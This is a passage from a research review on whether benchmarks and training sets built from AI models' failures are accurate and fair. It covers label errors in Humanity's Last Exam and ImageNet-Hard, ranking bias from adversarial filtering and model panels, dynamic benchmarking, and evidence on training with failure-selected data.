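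Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't count towards a model's score, but others changed the answer. One medical question involved damage that caused a complete oculomotor palsy (a paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements). The original key placed the damage in the reticular formation, but the revised answer is the midbrain, where that nerve begins.

Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision. The last two columns of the table cover only the items whose question or answer changed.

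| Model | All, original | All, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
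| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many questions had a fault that affected scores. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 points on the changed questions and 7.8 points overall. If all of its gain came from the changed questions, they make up 7.8/29.9, or about 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives nearly the same figure for most of the other models. This estimate is well above the organisers' 15.4%, but it includes faulty wording as well as wrong answers.

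The questions that were later corrected looked like the hardest ones on the original exam. After correction, every model did better on them than on the exam as a whole, so they may have looked hard only because they had errors.

But the revision process could also have produced some of this gain. The experts could see the models' answers, and models proposed some of the corrections. If a model's confident answer swayed an expert in a doubtful case, the new key would agree with models more often than it should. Zhai and colleagues say that the experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In any case, the order of the models hardly changed, so the old exam was more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much they knew.

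### Where scores stand now

When Humanity's Last Exam was released, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. The organisers acknowledge that these scores were low partly by design, since they had filtered out questions that such models could answer. Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was slightly early for models working without tools. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code, according to an evaluation summary titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. Claude Fable 5 led the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* in August 2026 with 55.5%.

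At this level, the faulty questions matter much more than they did at the start. If 26% of the questions are faulty and a model is marked wrong on four-fifths of them, as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were, it loses about 21 points on faulty questions. Claude Mythos Preview lost 43 points without tools, so roughly half of its apparent mistakes could be on faulty questions. o1 lost 92 points, so faulty questions could account for at most 28% of its mistakes. The estimate for Mythos Preview is crude, but Guo found a similar share on ImageNet-Hard, where about half of the best classifiers' errors were on images whose accepted labels were all wrong.

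In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original as a legacy test. The exam's organisers also plan a version called HLE-Rolling, which they will keep correcting and adding to.

### Failure screens that did less harm

A test built from model failures isn't always full of wrong labels. Guo had a volunteer label 200 images from the published ImageNet-A without seeing any model's answers. Of the 140 images the volunteer could decide on, 10% had a wrong label, which is no more than in ImageNet itself. After screening for images that models got wrong, ImageNet-A's builders had people pick out clear pictures of single objects, which probably removed many of the wrong labels. The 10% figure is imprecise because the volunteer found the other 60 images unclear.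 Depending on how those are counted, the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

AdVQA, a benchmark of questions that people wrote about pictures and a model then got wrong, was a bigger surprise. Guo expected more disagreement about the answers than in VQA v2, an older benchmark of the same type, where annotators often disagree. For one VQA v2 question about why an animal's stripe looks the way it does, the official answer is "photoshop", which one person out of ten gave. Fewer than half of the annotators gave the official answer on 19.2% of VQA v2 questions, compared with only 10.5% of AdVQA questions by a nearly identical measure. AdVQA's builders had shown every question to at least two more people and dropped any that couldn't be answered from the picture. Guo suggests that this check explains the lower figure, but thought of that explanation only after seeing the result, and the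 two benchmarks also use different pictures.

Wrong labels can also be common without changing scores much. In the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, 32% of the images have no correct label among the accepted answers, even though the builders had already removed 2,280 doubtful images. When Guo rescored the best classifier using only the objects that people had found in each picture, its accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, an increase small enough to be chance.

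The overall score barely moved because two large changes had nearly cancelled out. The classifier gained about 9 points from the 26% of its original errors that were now marked correct. It lost about 8 points from the 13% of its original successes where it had given the same wrong answer as the key. In total, the marking changed on more than one image in six. This mostly doesn't matter for ranking classifiers, since none of the top ten moved more than two places, but someone who studies individual failures to learn what a model doesn't know would often be misled.

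The new score also leaves out 697 images in which the annotators found nothing from ImageNet's list of classes. The classifier matched the original label on half of them. It may have learnt the habits of the original labellers, or the new annotators may have missed some objects.

### Checks that help

Guo's use of a volunteer is a good example of a blind check. The 450 items included 20 repeats of earlier items and 30 controls, on which both relabellings agreed about whether the label was right. Among the controls that could be scored, the volunteer never called a correct label wrong but missed 4 of the 14 wrong labels. In the part of ImageNet-Hard that doesn't come from ImageNet, the volunteer found wrong labels on 41% of the images. If the volunteer catches only 10 out of 14 wrong labels, the true share is about 0.41 × 14/10, or 57%. That figure is very uncertain because there were so few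 controls, but they suggest that 41% is probably too low.

AI judges are cheaper but much less dependable. Guo used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to check labels, counting a label as wrong if both models marked it wrong. They caught 68% of the wrong labels on validation images left after a screen, but only 1 of the 14 that the volunteer had found on ImageNet-A.

It should also help if reviewers don't know that the models failed. The models had already failed every question that reached the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam, and a reviewer who knows this may take the failure as a sign of a good, hard question. The organisers could have mixed in questions that the models had answered correctly, and asked reviewers to solve each question before seeing the official answer. This would also have shown whether wrong keys were more common among the questions the models failed. None of these studies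 tested whether blinding changes reviewers' decisions, but it would add little to the cost of a review.

Where people have already relabelled a large dataset, such as ImageNet's validation images, the cheapest check is to run the same models and selection rule on it and count the wrong labels among the selected items. This tests the rule rather than the new items, so it can't account for any cleaning the builder does afterwards. Expert exam questions have no large relabelled set, so the builder would have to pay experts to solve a random sample of the selected questions.

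Checking every surviving item is better still, and it can leave items that are hard. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept only those that both relabellings confirmed as showing the labelled object and nothing else from ImageNet's list. Only 444 images remained, but they were hard. The 36 classifiers not used in the screen averaged 44% accuracy on them, compared with 22% on all 5,735 and 79% on ImageNet as a whole.

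## Whether a test built from one model's failures is fair to others

A test built from one model's failures can be unfair even if its answer key is perfect. Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions. Each gets 200 wrong, so both score 80%, and 100 of the questions they miss are the same. On a test made up of only the 200 questions A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. Using the questions B got wrong instead reverses the scores.

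A weaker model can even come first. Suppose model C gets 300 of the 1,000 questions wrong, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of A and B. It should score about 70% on either test, ahead of both better models.

| Model | All 1,000 questions | A's 200 failures | B's 200 failures | The 300 that A or B failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

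In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) warn that building a test from one model's failures gives developers a reason to build models that are "different without being better". For example, a developer could avoid all the data used to train that model, so that the new model makes different mistakes. Many of those mistakes would be on questions the original model answered correctly, which aren't in the test.

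The last column of the table shows a partial remedy. If the builder keeps every question that either A or B failed, the two models tie again, because both passed all 700 missing questions. But C still comes out far ahead, because the builder didn't add its failures. A test built this way can fairly compare the models whose failures were used to build it, but not a later model.

Real models' mistakes overlap more than C's do here, because some questions are hard for all of them, so the distortion should be smaller in practice. Several studies have tried to measure it.

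### Failures that don't repeat

A language model can answer the same question differently on different attempts. Suppose model A always passes 700 of 1,000 questions, always fails 100, and passes each of the other 200 half the time. In one run, it will score about 80% and fail about 200 questions, half of which it passes half the time. If those failures become a test, A will pass about 50 of them on a fresh attempt, so its score will rise from 0% to about 25% without any improvement in the model. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of items chosen for an extreme result to give a less extreme one next time. Someone who updated A between the two runs might mistakenly credit the update for the higher score.

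Requiring eight failures in a row would remove nearly all the questions that A passes half the time but keep many that A passes only occasionally.

*MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge steps of medical reasoning, has a hard subset chosen by four criteria. One was that GPT-4o-mini, a small model, had failed the underlying question in all eight attempts. Nine leading models scored on average only 1.5 points lower on this subset than on the full test, and one did no worse. Despite the other three criteria, and the difference between answering a medical question and checking someone's reasoning about it, items based on a small model's persistent failures evidently needn't be much harder for strong models.

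### Eighteen models as filters

The most thorough early study is Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They took 18 language models and used each one in turn as the target model for AFLite, the filtering algorithm that removes items with accidental giveaways. It works as follows:

1. Train the target model on a small part of the training data, then use it to turn each item into a list of numbers.
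2. Train many simple classifiers to predict the answer from those numbers, each on a different random subset of the items.
3. For each item, work out what share of the classifiers that had not trained on it predict its recorded answer.
4. Remove the items for which this share is above a threshold.
5. Repeat with the remaining items until a round removes very few.

Phang and colleagues filtered the test items with the same classifiers and threshold, but never trained the classifiers on those items. The remaining items have answers that are hard to predict from the target model's representation of them. The model itself doesn't necessarily get these items wrong, so it doesn't automatically score zero.

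They did this for four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. They then evaluated all 18 models on every filtered test, using versions trained separately from those in the filter.

Filtering with a stronger target model generally made the test harder for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, where random guessing gets 33%, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The two common-sense tests also became harder, although most models stayed well above chance.

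The ranking of the models changed with the choice of target model, especially on MNLI and SNLI. Some of these changes were probably noise. With a strong target model, all 18 scores on those two datasets fell between about 35% and 45%, so neighbouring models were only 0.6 points apart on average. If 1,000 items had remained, each score would have had a standard error of about 1.5 points. Several models were also nearly tied on the full tests, including five that scored between 92.6% and 93.1% on SNLI. On the common-sense tests, where scores stayed further apart, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

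Noise is a much worse explanation for the target models' drop in rank. When the model taking the test had the same pretrained base as the target model, it nearly always fell several places and never rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. Since Phang and colleagues had trained the two versions separately, the drop can't just be regression to the mean after one unlucky run. The pretrained base must have persistent weaknesses that the filter picks up.

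Filtering also selected items on which people disagree. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI item, and at least three had to agree for it to enter the dataset. Agreement on the items that remained after filtering was lower when the target model was stronger, while agreement on the items that AFLite removed in its first round was consistently high. Some of the disputed labels may be mistakes, but others are matters of interpretation, such as whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich", an example from Bowman and Dahl. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such items and asking models to predict how many people give each answer.

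Phang and colleagues found similar but weaker evidence in two datasets made by adversarial data collection, where people write questions to fool a model. ANLI uses the same kind of sentence pairs as MNLI. Its writers tried to fool BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the next two. In those later rounds, most models scored about as well as random guessing, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance, as expected if the writers had found its particular weaknesses. AdversarialQA has separate sets of reading questions written against three models, and the sets written against stronger models were harder for all the models. Only two of the target models in these datasets were among the 18, so they don't draw firm conclusions about the size of the penalty.

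### What a score on such a test means

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) concludes that absolute scores on tests built from a model's failures are meaningless as measures of what a model can do. Bowman points out that if a model makes any mistakes, however rare, somebody can build a test on which it scores 0%. A careful, well-qualified person will sometimes disagree with the majority on a matter of interpretation, and would also score 0% on a test made only of those items.

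Bowman found one published paper that made this mistake. It used ANLI results to argue that language models ignore negation, without mentioning how ANLI's writers had chosen the items.

Comparisons over time can still be informative. If later models do much better than earlier ones on the same fixed items, and none of these models helped to select the items, something has improved. But the builder's choice of items determined the starting scores, as "Humanity's Last Exam" acknowledges about its early results.

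In the 2021 paper, Bowman treated ranking models as a largely separate issue. A later talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, is more critical and calls the method "unfixably broken as a way of creating benchmark test sets". It still recommends the method for comparing the robustness of a known set of models, as in the example of A, B and C. For benchmarks, Bowman would use models' failures to decide which skills to test, then hire careful people to collect a representative sample of questions about those skills.

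Bowman and Dahl list four things a good benchmark should do:

- A high score should mean that a model does the task well across its whole range.
- The answers should be correct, and ambiguous items should get special treatment or be left out.
- The test should be large enough, or hard enough, to detect differences that matter.
- It should not reward models for harmful social biases.

Selecting a model's failures directly helps only with the third of these. It can undermine the first because it removes skills the target model has mastered, so the test might not reveal that a new model has lost one of them. Phang and colleagues' results on disputed labels show that it can also undermine the second.

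### The case for hard items

The third requirement is serious, however. When leading models score 98% on an ordinary test, it is hard to show that one is better. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes a twentieth of the errors, the same proportion as an improvement from 80% to 81%. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting the smaller improvement takes a hundred times as many questions. That seems too high, since scores near 100% also vary less by chance, and the usual formula for comparing two percentages gives about 12 times as many. Either way, writing and checking the questions would take a lot of work.

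A question that every model passes doesn't help compare them, so removing easy questions can save a lot of effort. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, has a hard version that *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes as 1,000 examples especially difficult for the leading models. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates benchmarks partly by how well they separate leading models, gives the hard version 0.588 and the full version 0.448.

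Wider gaps between scores are not necessarily more accurate. Models A and B are equally good, but their scores differ by 50 points on a test made of A's failures. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) describes a less artificial case from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software. Researchers rescored the thirty best systems using only the problems that some but not all of the top twenty had solved. The scores spread out and three neighbouring pairs swapped places, but still no neighbours were statistically distinguishable. Each swapped pair must have included a system from outside the top twenty, because removing problems that all twenty solved, or all twenty failed, can't change the order among them.

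Strict selection can also leave very few items. MathArena, which tests models on mathematics competitions, built a set called Apex from problems that the leading models could not solve. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which uses Apex to score a newer model, reports that the set has 12 problems, so each is worth more than 8 points. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that choosing unsolved problems made flawed questions more likely. A companion set of 48 problems, on which the earlier models scored about 50%, is probably more useful for ranking models.

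### Sharing the penalty among a panel

Phang and colleagues suggest that using a varied set of target models might reduce the penalty for any one of them. Li tested this idea with stored results from many language models. Two widely used benchmarks also select items based on several models' results. BigCodeBench-Hard keeps programming tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solve. MMLU-Pro started from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly.

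On such a panel, a model's own vote can never raise its score. The vote matters only when the other members are so evenly split that it decides whether the question stays. In those cases, the question stays if the model fails it and goes if the model passes it. Let s be the model's score if an outside model votes in its place. Let e be the number of questions that stay only because the model itself votes, l the number that would stay only if the outsider voted, and n the number that stay when the model votes. The model's own vote then costs it

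[e × s + l × (1 − s)] / n,

which is never negative. Suppose 200 questions stay under either panel, the model would score 40% with the outsider voting, and ten questions move in each direction. The model loses ten right answers and gains ten wrong ones, so it gets 70 right instead of 80. Its score falls by 5 points, to 35%.

The real penalties were about that size for small panels and much smaller for large ones. On BigCodeBench, a model in a panel of 8 lost 4.07 points on average, compared with 0.39 in a panel of 96. On MMLU, the loss was 6.48 points in a panel of 8 and 1.03 in a panel of 64.

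Li also checked how much of the penalty was specific to the recorded answers. BigCodeBench presents each task in two prompt formats. When panels voted using one format and Li scored their members on the other, the penalty was about a third as large. So most of the penalty disappeared with new answers, much as regression to the mean predicts, but a real weakness remained. The new prompts were also worded differently, so repeating the same prompt might preserve more of the penalty.

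The penalty also applies to models related to panel members. Li compared panels in which four of eight members came from one family, such as Qwen or Mistral, with panels in which only one did. Models from that family that had not voted scored 0.66 points lower, relative to similar models from other families, when the panel had four members from their family instead of one. This part of the penalty is small, but Li found that it did not shrink with panel size. Adding members doesn't remove it if the larger panel also includes more related models.

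MMLU-Pro is a good case because four of the eight votes came from models in the Llama-2 family. Li ranked models by their scores on the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept, about half of the original test, and compared this with their ranking on all the MMLU questions.

| Pairs of models | Number of pairs | Pairs that changed order | Expected from random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five panel members and 70 unrelated models | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 |
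| The same, both models at 30% or more on the kept questions | 595 | 7 | 1–8 |
| A Llama-2-7b descendant and an unrelated model | 770 | 315 | 1–9 |

Most of the order changes in the first row involved models that were close to guessing on the kept questions, where 25% is chance. Among the better models, the order changed no more than it would on random questions. The third row is stronger evidence of unfairness, because when Li tried random subsets with similar difficulty, subjects and mix of correct answer letters, they changed the order of only 34 to 44 of the 770 pairs. Once Li included 79 descendants of the panel members, 36 reversals were too large to attribute to chance, and in every one the model that fell behind descended from Llama-2.

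The panel may not be the only cause, because people later reviewed MMLU-Pro's questions and the published data don't show which ones they removed. The models in this comparison are also old. On BigCodeBench-Hard, 935 of 11,628 pairs of models changed order, which is within the range of 615 to 975 for random subsets of the same size. Panels therefore risk making rankings unfair, but they don't always do so.

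A builder can check for such effects by comparing the families that did the filtering with other families. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compares 15 models from the five filtering families with three from other families. Its builders were worried about the opposite bias, that the filter might raise the scores of the families that took part. Three outside models are too few for a precise comparison, but the check takes little extra work when a builder is already testing many models. Li also recommends that builders name every model on the panel, publish each one's results question by question, and report the panel's scores separately.

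Even selecting items for reasons unrelated to model failures can change close rankings. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) selected questions that were about equally difficult for different model families after adjusting for overall ability. They chose the questions using models from half of the developers, then scored models from the other half. Overall rankings stayed stable, but on four of five benchmarks, near-tied models changed places more often than on comparable random selections. A lead of less than one point on any such test is weak evidence that a model is better.

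### Repeated rounds of testing

Another response is to keep changing the target model. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a website where people try to write questions that a current model gets wrong. Other people check the answers, the new questions become test and training data, and a better model becomes the next target.

Dynabench also measures how often people succeed in fooling a model. On its first four tasks, between 33% and 44% of examples were confirmed errors. This measure can be much fairer than a fixed set of one model's failures, because each model faces questions written against it. If writers picked at random from the 1,000 questions in the invented example, they would fool A and B equally often. Bowman and Dahl, who otherwise criticise the approach, suggest competitions of this kind alongside ordinary benchmarks. The writers would need to be equally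 skilled and try equally hard against every model, so they should ideally be assigned to models at random.

Kiela and colleagues accept that the questions may depend too much on the target model, and propose using several models with different designs. They concede that they can't account for future models, but expect a varied group of good models to be a reasonable approximation. They didn't consider the dependence a big problem yet, because ANLI scores did not differ dramatically across models. Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa-Large scored below chance on ANLI, which suggests that this view was somewhat too optimistic.

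Each new model could also fix the latest failures but bring back earlier ones. Kiela and colleagues therefore recommend scoring models on all rounds, perhaps with more weight on recent ones, and on good fixed tests. They report an encouraging example from hate speech detection, where after four rounds the latest models had the highest accuracy on every round, and the final one scored 94% on a separate set of diagnostic tests.

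*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyzes how much progress such rounds can produce. Its simplest version assumes that developers can always train a model with an error rate of at most ε on the current data. People then find that model's failures and add them to the data for the next round, with each round's failures weighted equally. The final prediction is a majority vote of all the models.

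Suppose ε is 1% and the starting data are representative. The first model gets at most 1% of items wrong. Its failures make up half of the second model's data, so the second model can get at most 2% of those failures wrong. The first two models therefore share mistakes on at most 0.02% of all items. The same reasoning gives limits of 0.03% and 0.06% for the other two pairs among the first three models. A majority vote fails only if at least two models are wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum of these limits, 0.11%, which is much better than 1%.

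After three rounds, that kind of progress can stop. Shirali and colleagues prove that on some problems the error can stay above ε²/8 no matter how many rounds follow. This happens because each set of failures becomes a smaller part of the data. With 20 equally weighted sets, a model could get every item in one set wrong and still have an error rate of only 5%. Wrong or random labels add to the problem, because no model can learn to predict them and they soon make up a large share of the data.

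This result covers the worst case, so the paper also reports simulations on CIFAR-10 and SNLI, using only items that a base model had classified correctly so that perfect accuracy was possible. On both datasets, the error stopped falling before it reached zero. A more complicated scheme runs groups of three rounds and combines their results. It guarantees an error of order ε³ instead of ε², but needs nine rounds.

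The theory is about whether repeated rounds produce better models, and doesn't directly address whether they rank models fairly. But it supports scoring models on every round, since a model that does well on the latest failures may have gotten worse on older ones.

*EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for environmental models, addresses fairness more directly by choosing its next targets only from failures that several models share. It treats a failure as one model's own weakness if the other models succeed, and as a probable fault in the data if every model fails, including a standard reference model. It also checks the measurements against a physical conservation law. These rules should prevent the worst unfairness to a single model, but they could also exclude solvable problems that no current model can handle.

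### A comparison that would settle the question

A decisive study would start with a large pool of questions drawn at random from a clearly defined task, with carefully checked answers. Researchers would divide current models into two groups by developer, as Zheng and Yang did, and also keep models with a common ancestor in the same group. They would then build four tests of the same size from the pool. Two would use failures from the first group only, one from a single model and the other from a varied panel. The third would be drawn at random, and the fourth would be similar in difficulty to the failure tests, judged by how often people get each question wrong.

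The second group would then take all four tests, and the target models would take them with fresh attempts. A much larger random sample of questions would provide the reference ranking. If the failure tests matched that ranking better than the random test did, builders would have a good reason to use them for models that had no part in the selection. If the test based on human difficulty did just as well, builders would not need a target model. The researchers should repeat the comparison with models released a year later, since a new benchmark will mostly have to rank such models.

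Li's data record each model's result on each question, which is much of what this would require. But they include only one attempt per model in each prompt format, and no large new sample to serve as the reference.

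## Whether training data built from one model's failures helps

Items that make an unfair test can still make good training data. A model that keeps failing one type of question may need more training on that type, even if it is rare. But training on failures could make the model worse at other things, and one model's failures may be of little use for training the next one.

Much of the evidence comes from adversarial data collection. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, describe how they used it to build ANLI:

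1. A writer sees a short passage and a label, and writes a sentence that is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, depending on the label.
2. The model answers at once, and the writer sees the probability it gave to each label. If it was right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.
3. If it was wrong, two other people check the sentence, and a third settles any disagreement. The writer earns a bonus for a confirmed error.
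4. At the end of the round, the researchers train a new model on the new data as well as the old, and the next round begins.

One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The writer needed a sentence that was definitely correct, and wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The model answered "neither".

The three rounds produced about 19,000, 47,000 and 103,000 items. Confirmed errors made up 18% of items in the first round, 8% in the second and 9% in the third, which used more varied passages. Most of the training items therefore did not cause a model error. Nie and colleagues kept these items without checking their labels.

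"Adversarial NLI" tested whether the data helped by replacing part of RoBERTa's ordinary training data with ANLI, keeping the total size the same. Accuracy on new items rose from 48% to 73% for the first round, from 25% to 42% for the second, and from 31% to 41% for the third. Accuracy on the ordinary SNLI and MNLI tests changed by at most 0.1 points, probably because ordinary items still made up about five-sixths of the training data.

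### Failures of weaker and stronger models

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) varied the strength of the target model. Their writers asked questions that could be answered with a phrase from a given passage. They wrote a separate set of 10,000 training questions against each of three targets: BiDAF (an older and weaker network), BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows RoBERTa's scores after training on each set, or on 10,000 ordinary questions from the SQuAD dataset. The scores give partial credit for overlapping words.

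| RoBERTa's training questions | Ordinary SQuAD questions | BiDAF's failures | BERT's failures | RoBERTa's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD questions | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| BiDAF's failures | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| BERT's failures | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| RoBERTa's failures | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Bartolo and colleagues found that questions BiDAF had failed were almost as useful as RoBERTa's own failures for training RoBERTa to answer the questions it had failed. They also lowered its performance on ordinary questions less. This loss disappeared when RoBERTa was also trained on all of SQuAD. Adding RoBERTa's own failures to SQuAD raised its score on such questions from 26.7 to 45.9 and left its SQuAD score about the same.

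BiDAF itself learnt almost nothing from its failures. After training on them, it scored 11.6 on new questions of the same kind, compared with 15.7 after training on ordinary questions, and its SQuAD score fell from 54.3 to 20.9. A model can be too limited to learn from its own failures even when a stronger model learns a lot from them.

Some of the improvement on a model's own failures comes from chance differences between training runs. By design, BERT got none of the questions written against it exactly right, but new copies trained on the same data from different random starts got about 19% right. The table avoids this problem because it compares newly trained models with one another.

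### A randomised comparison

Adversarial and ordinary datasets usually differ in their writers and passages, so differences in results might have nothing to do with the target model. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) removed these differences by assigning writers at random to three groups and giving each group the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model. Writers earned $0.75 for five questions, and those with a target model earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it.

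Kaushik and colleagues made three training sets of about 11,300 questions each from the questions about BERT's passages, with equal numbers from each passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT, the second was a random sample of the same writers' questions, and the third contained ordinary questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that RoBERTa got exactly right after training on each set, either alone or added to 23,100 existing questions. The adversarial test is Bartolo and colleagues' set of questions written against RoBERTa. The other figures are averages over 12 datasets from other sources.

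| Training questions | Adversarial test, alone | Other datasets, alone | Adversarial test, added | Other datasets, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new questions | – | – | 15.7 | 46.6 |
| Only those that fooled BERT | 21.9 | 38.0 | 25.2 | 42.2 |
| Random draw from the same writers | 21.3 | 42.6 | 24.6 | 47.0 |
| Ordinary questions | 12.8 | 43.9 | 16.1 | 47.7 |

Training on questions that fooled BERT helped on the adversarial test but hurt on the other datasets, where RoBERTa did worse than with no new questions. The random draw gave nearly the same gain on the adversarial test and did almost as well as ordinary questions on the other datasets. So it seems useful to ask people to try to fool a model, but a mistake to keep only the questions that succeed.

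One likely reason is that the questions that fooled the model cover a narrower range. BERT was good at dates, so only 50 of the 1,130 held-out questions that fooled it began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary ones. Wrong reference answers may be another reason. Kaushik and colleagues had other people check only about a fifth of the questions, and selecting items a model gets wrong tends to concentrate faulty ones, as Guo found with ImageNet. The study doesn't separate the two explanations.

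### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round was too few, so they ran 20. They used the same kind of task as ANLI, but with only two labels and ten paragraphs. One group of writers worked without a model, the second wrote against a model that never changed, and the third wrote against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences. At least three other people labelled each sentence without seeing the original label, and about 7,000 sentences per group passed this check. For the test, researchers wrote 1,000 new items about the same paragraphs without a model.

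Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, then lost its advantage. By the end, models trained on data from the group with the retrained model reached 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than those trained on ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. Each adversarial item cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value because accuracy with ordinary data soon levelled off.

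This result is compatible with the findings of Kaushik and colleagues, who ran only one round. In the longer study, ordinary data was also ahead after one round. But retraining the target model can't fully explain the later reversal, because data written against the unchanging model also beat ordinary data by the end.

The number of examples per passage probably also matters. Wallace and colleagues collected around 700 checked sentences per paragraph, while the training sets in the randomised study had about three questions per passage. People who have to write hundreds of sentences about one paragraph may start repeating the obvious ones, and writing against a target model gives them a reason to look for new ones. The sentences written against the retrained model were longer and more varied than the ordinary ones.

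The choice of test also matters. The 20-round study mainly tested models on the same ten paragraphs, and on two outside tests, MNLI and HANS, none of the three datasets made much difference. Training on failures helped a model learn a small area that the data covered thoroughly, but neither study found a general improvement on unfamiliar material.

### Training a different model

Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, a newer model that was not used to collect the data. Its accuracy was 83.1% with the ordinary data and 85.8% with the data from the retrained model. That is 16% fewer errors, so much of the advantage carried over to ALBERT.

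Active learning has a worse record. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) used one model to choose which items to label, then trained a different model on them. They used three kinds of text classifier, four datasets, and selection rules including uncertainty sampling and BALD. Training on the chosen items beat training on an equal number of random items in 60.9% of comparisons when the model that chose the items was also trained on them, and in 37.5% when a different model was.

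The differences were often small. On film reviews, for example, one neural network was right 67.2% of the time after training on random items, 67.0% after training on items it chose itself, and 65.1% after training on items a simpler classifier chose. Training on another model's choices worked better for finding names in text, where items chosen by either model usually beat random ones.

Later work found similar problems with newer models. *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) found that neither BERT nor ELECTRA could be used to choose data for the other, although they are similar in size. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) links successful reuse to how similar the two models' selections would have been.

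Items people wrote to fool a model have transferred better to other models than items chosen because a model was uncertain about them. This may be because a person has to find something the model gets wrong, and other models may get it wrong too. But the tasks and models also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Failures as a guide to new problems

Those experiments used models much weaker than today's. Recent systems often use failures to decide what new training items to create, instead of training only on the failed items.

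Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, built mathematics training problems from a model's failures. They first trained the model by reinforcement learning and recorded its accuracy on each problem. A problem counted as a weakness if the model's accuracy on it never reached 50% and was falling. Another language model then listed the concepts behind these problems and combined them into new problems, with more problems for the topics the model failed most. A reasoning model supplied the answers, and the researchers dropped problems on which fewer than half of its attempts agreed. Although the topics came from the model's failures, the researchers kept only problems of middling difficulty, such as those the model being trained solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

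A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on eight mathematics tests after this training, compared with 46.7% after equally long training on the original problems. The gain was 7.7 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 2.5 for a 3-billion-parameter one. Part of the 7-billion-parameter model's 10-point gain may be luck, since two of the tests are small competitions scored on a single attempt. Liang and colleagues also report averages over 32 attempts for those two tests, and the gain is 8.3 points when those averages are used instead.

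This comparison doesn't show how much the failures themselves contributed. The improved model trained on up to 40,000 new problems that the other model never saw, and new problems on randomly chosen topics might have helped too. A fairer comparison would generate and filter the same number of problems from random topics.

### Failures found by automated search

Software can now search for failures without human writers. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, start from existing questions and have a language model write new ones. The search alternates between questions on new topics and small variations on questions it has already tried. It uses web search and code to check the answers. To decide which question to build on next, it gives each option the score

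failure rate + β√(log N / n),

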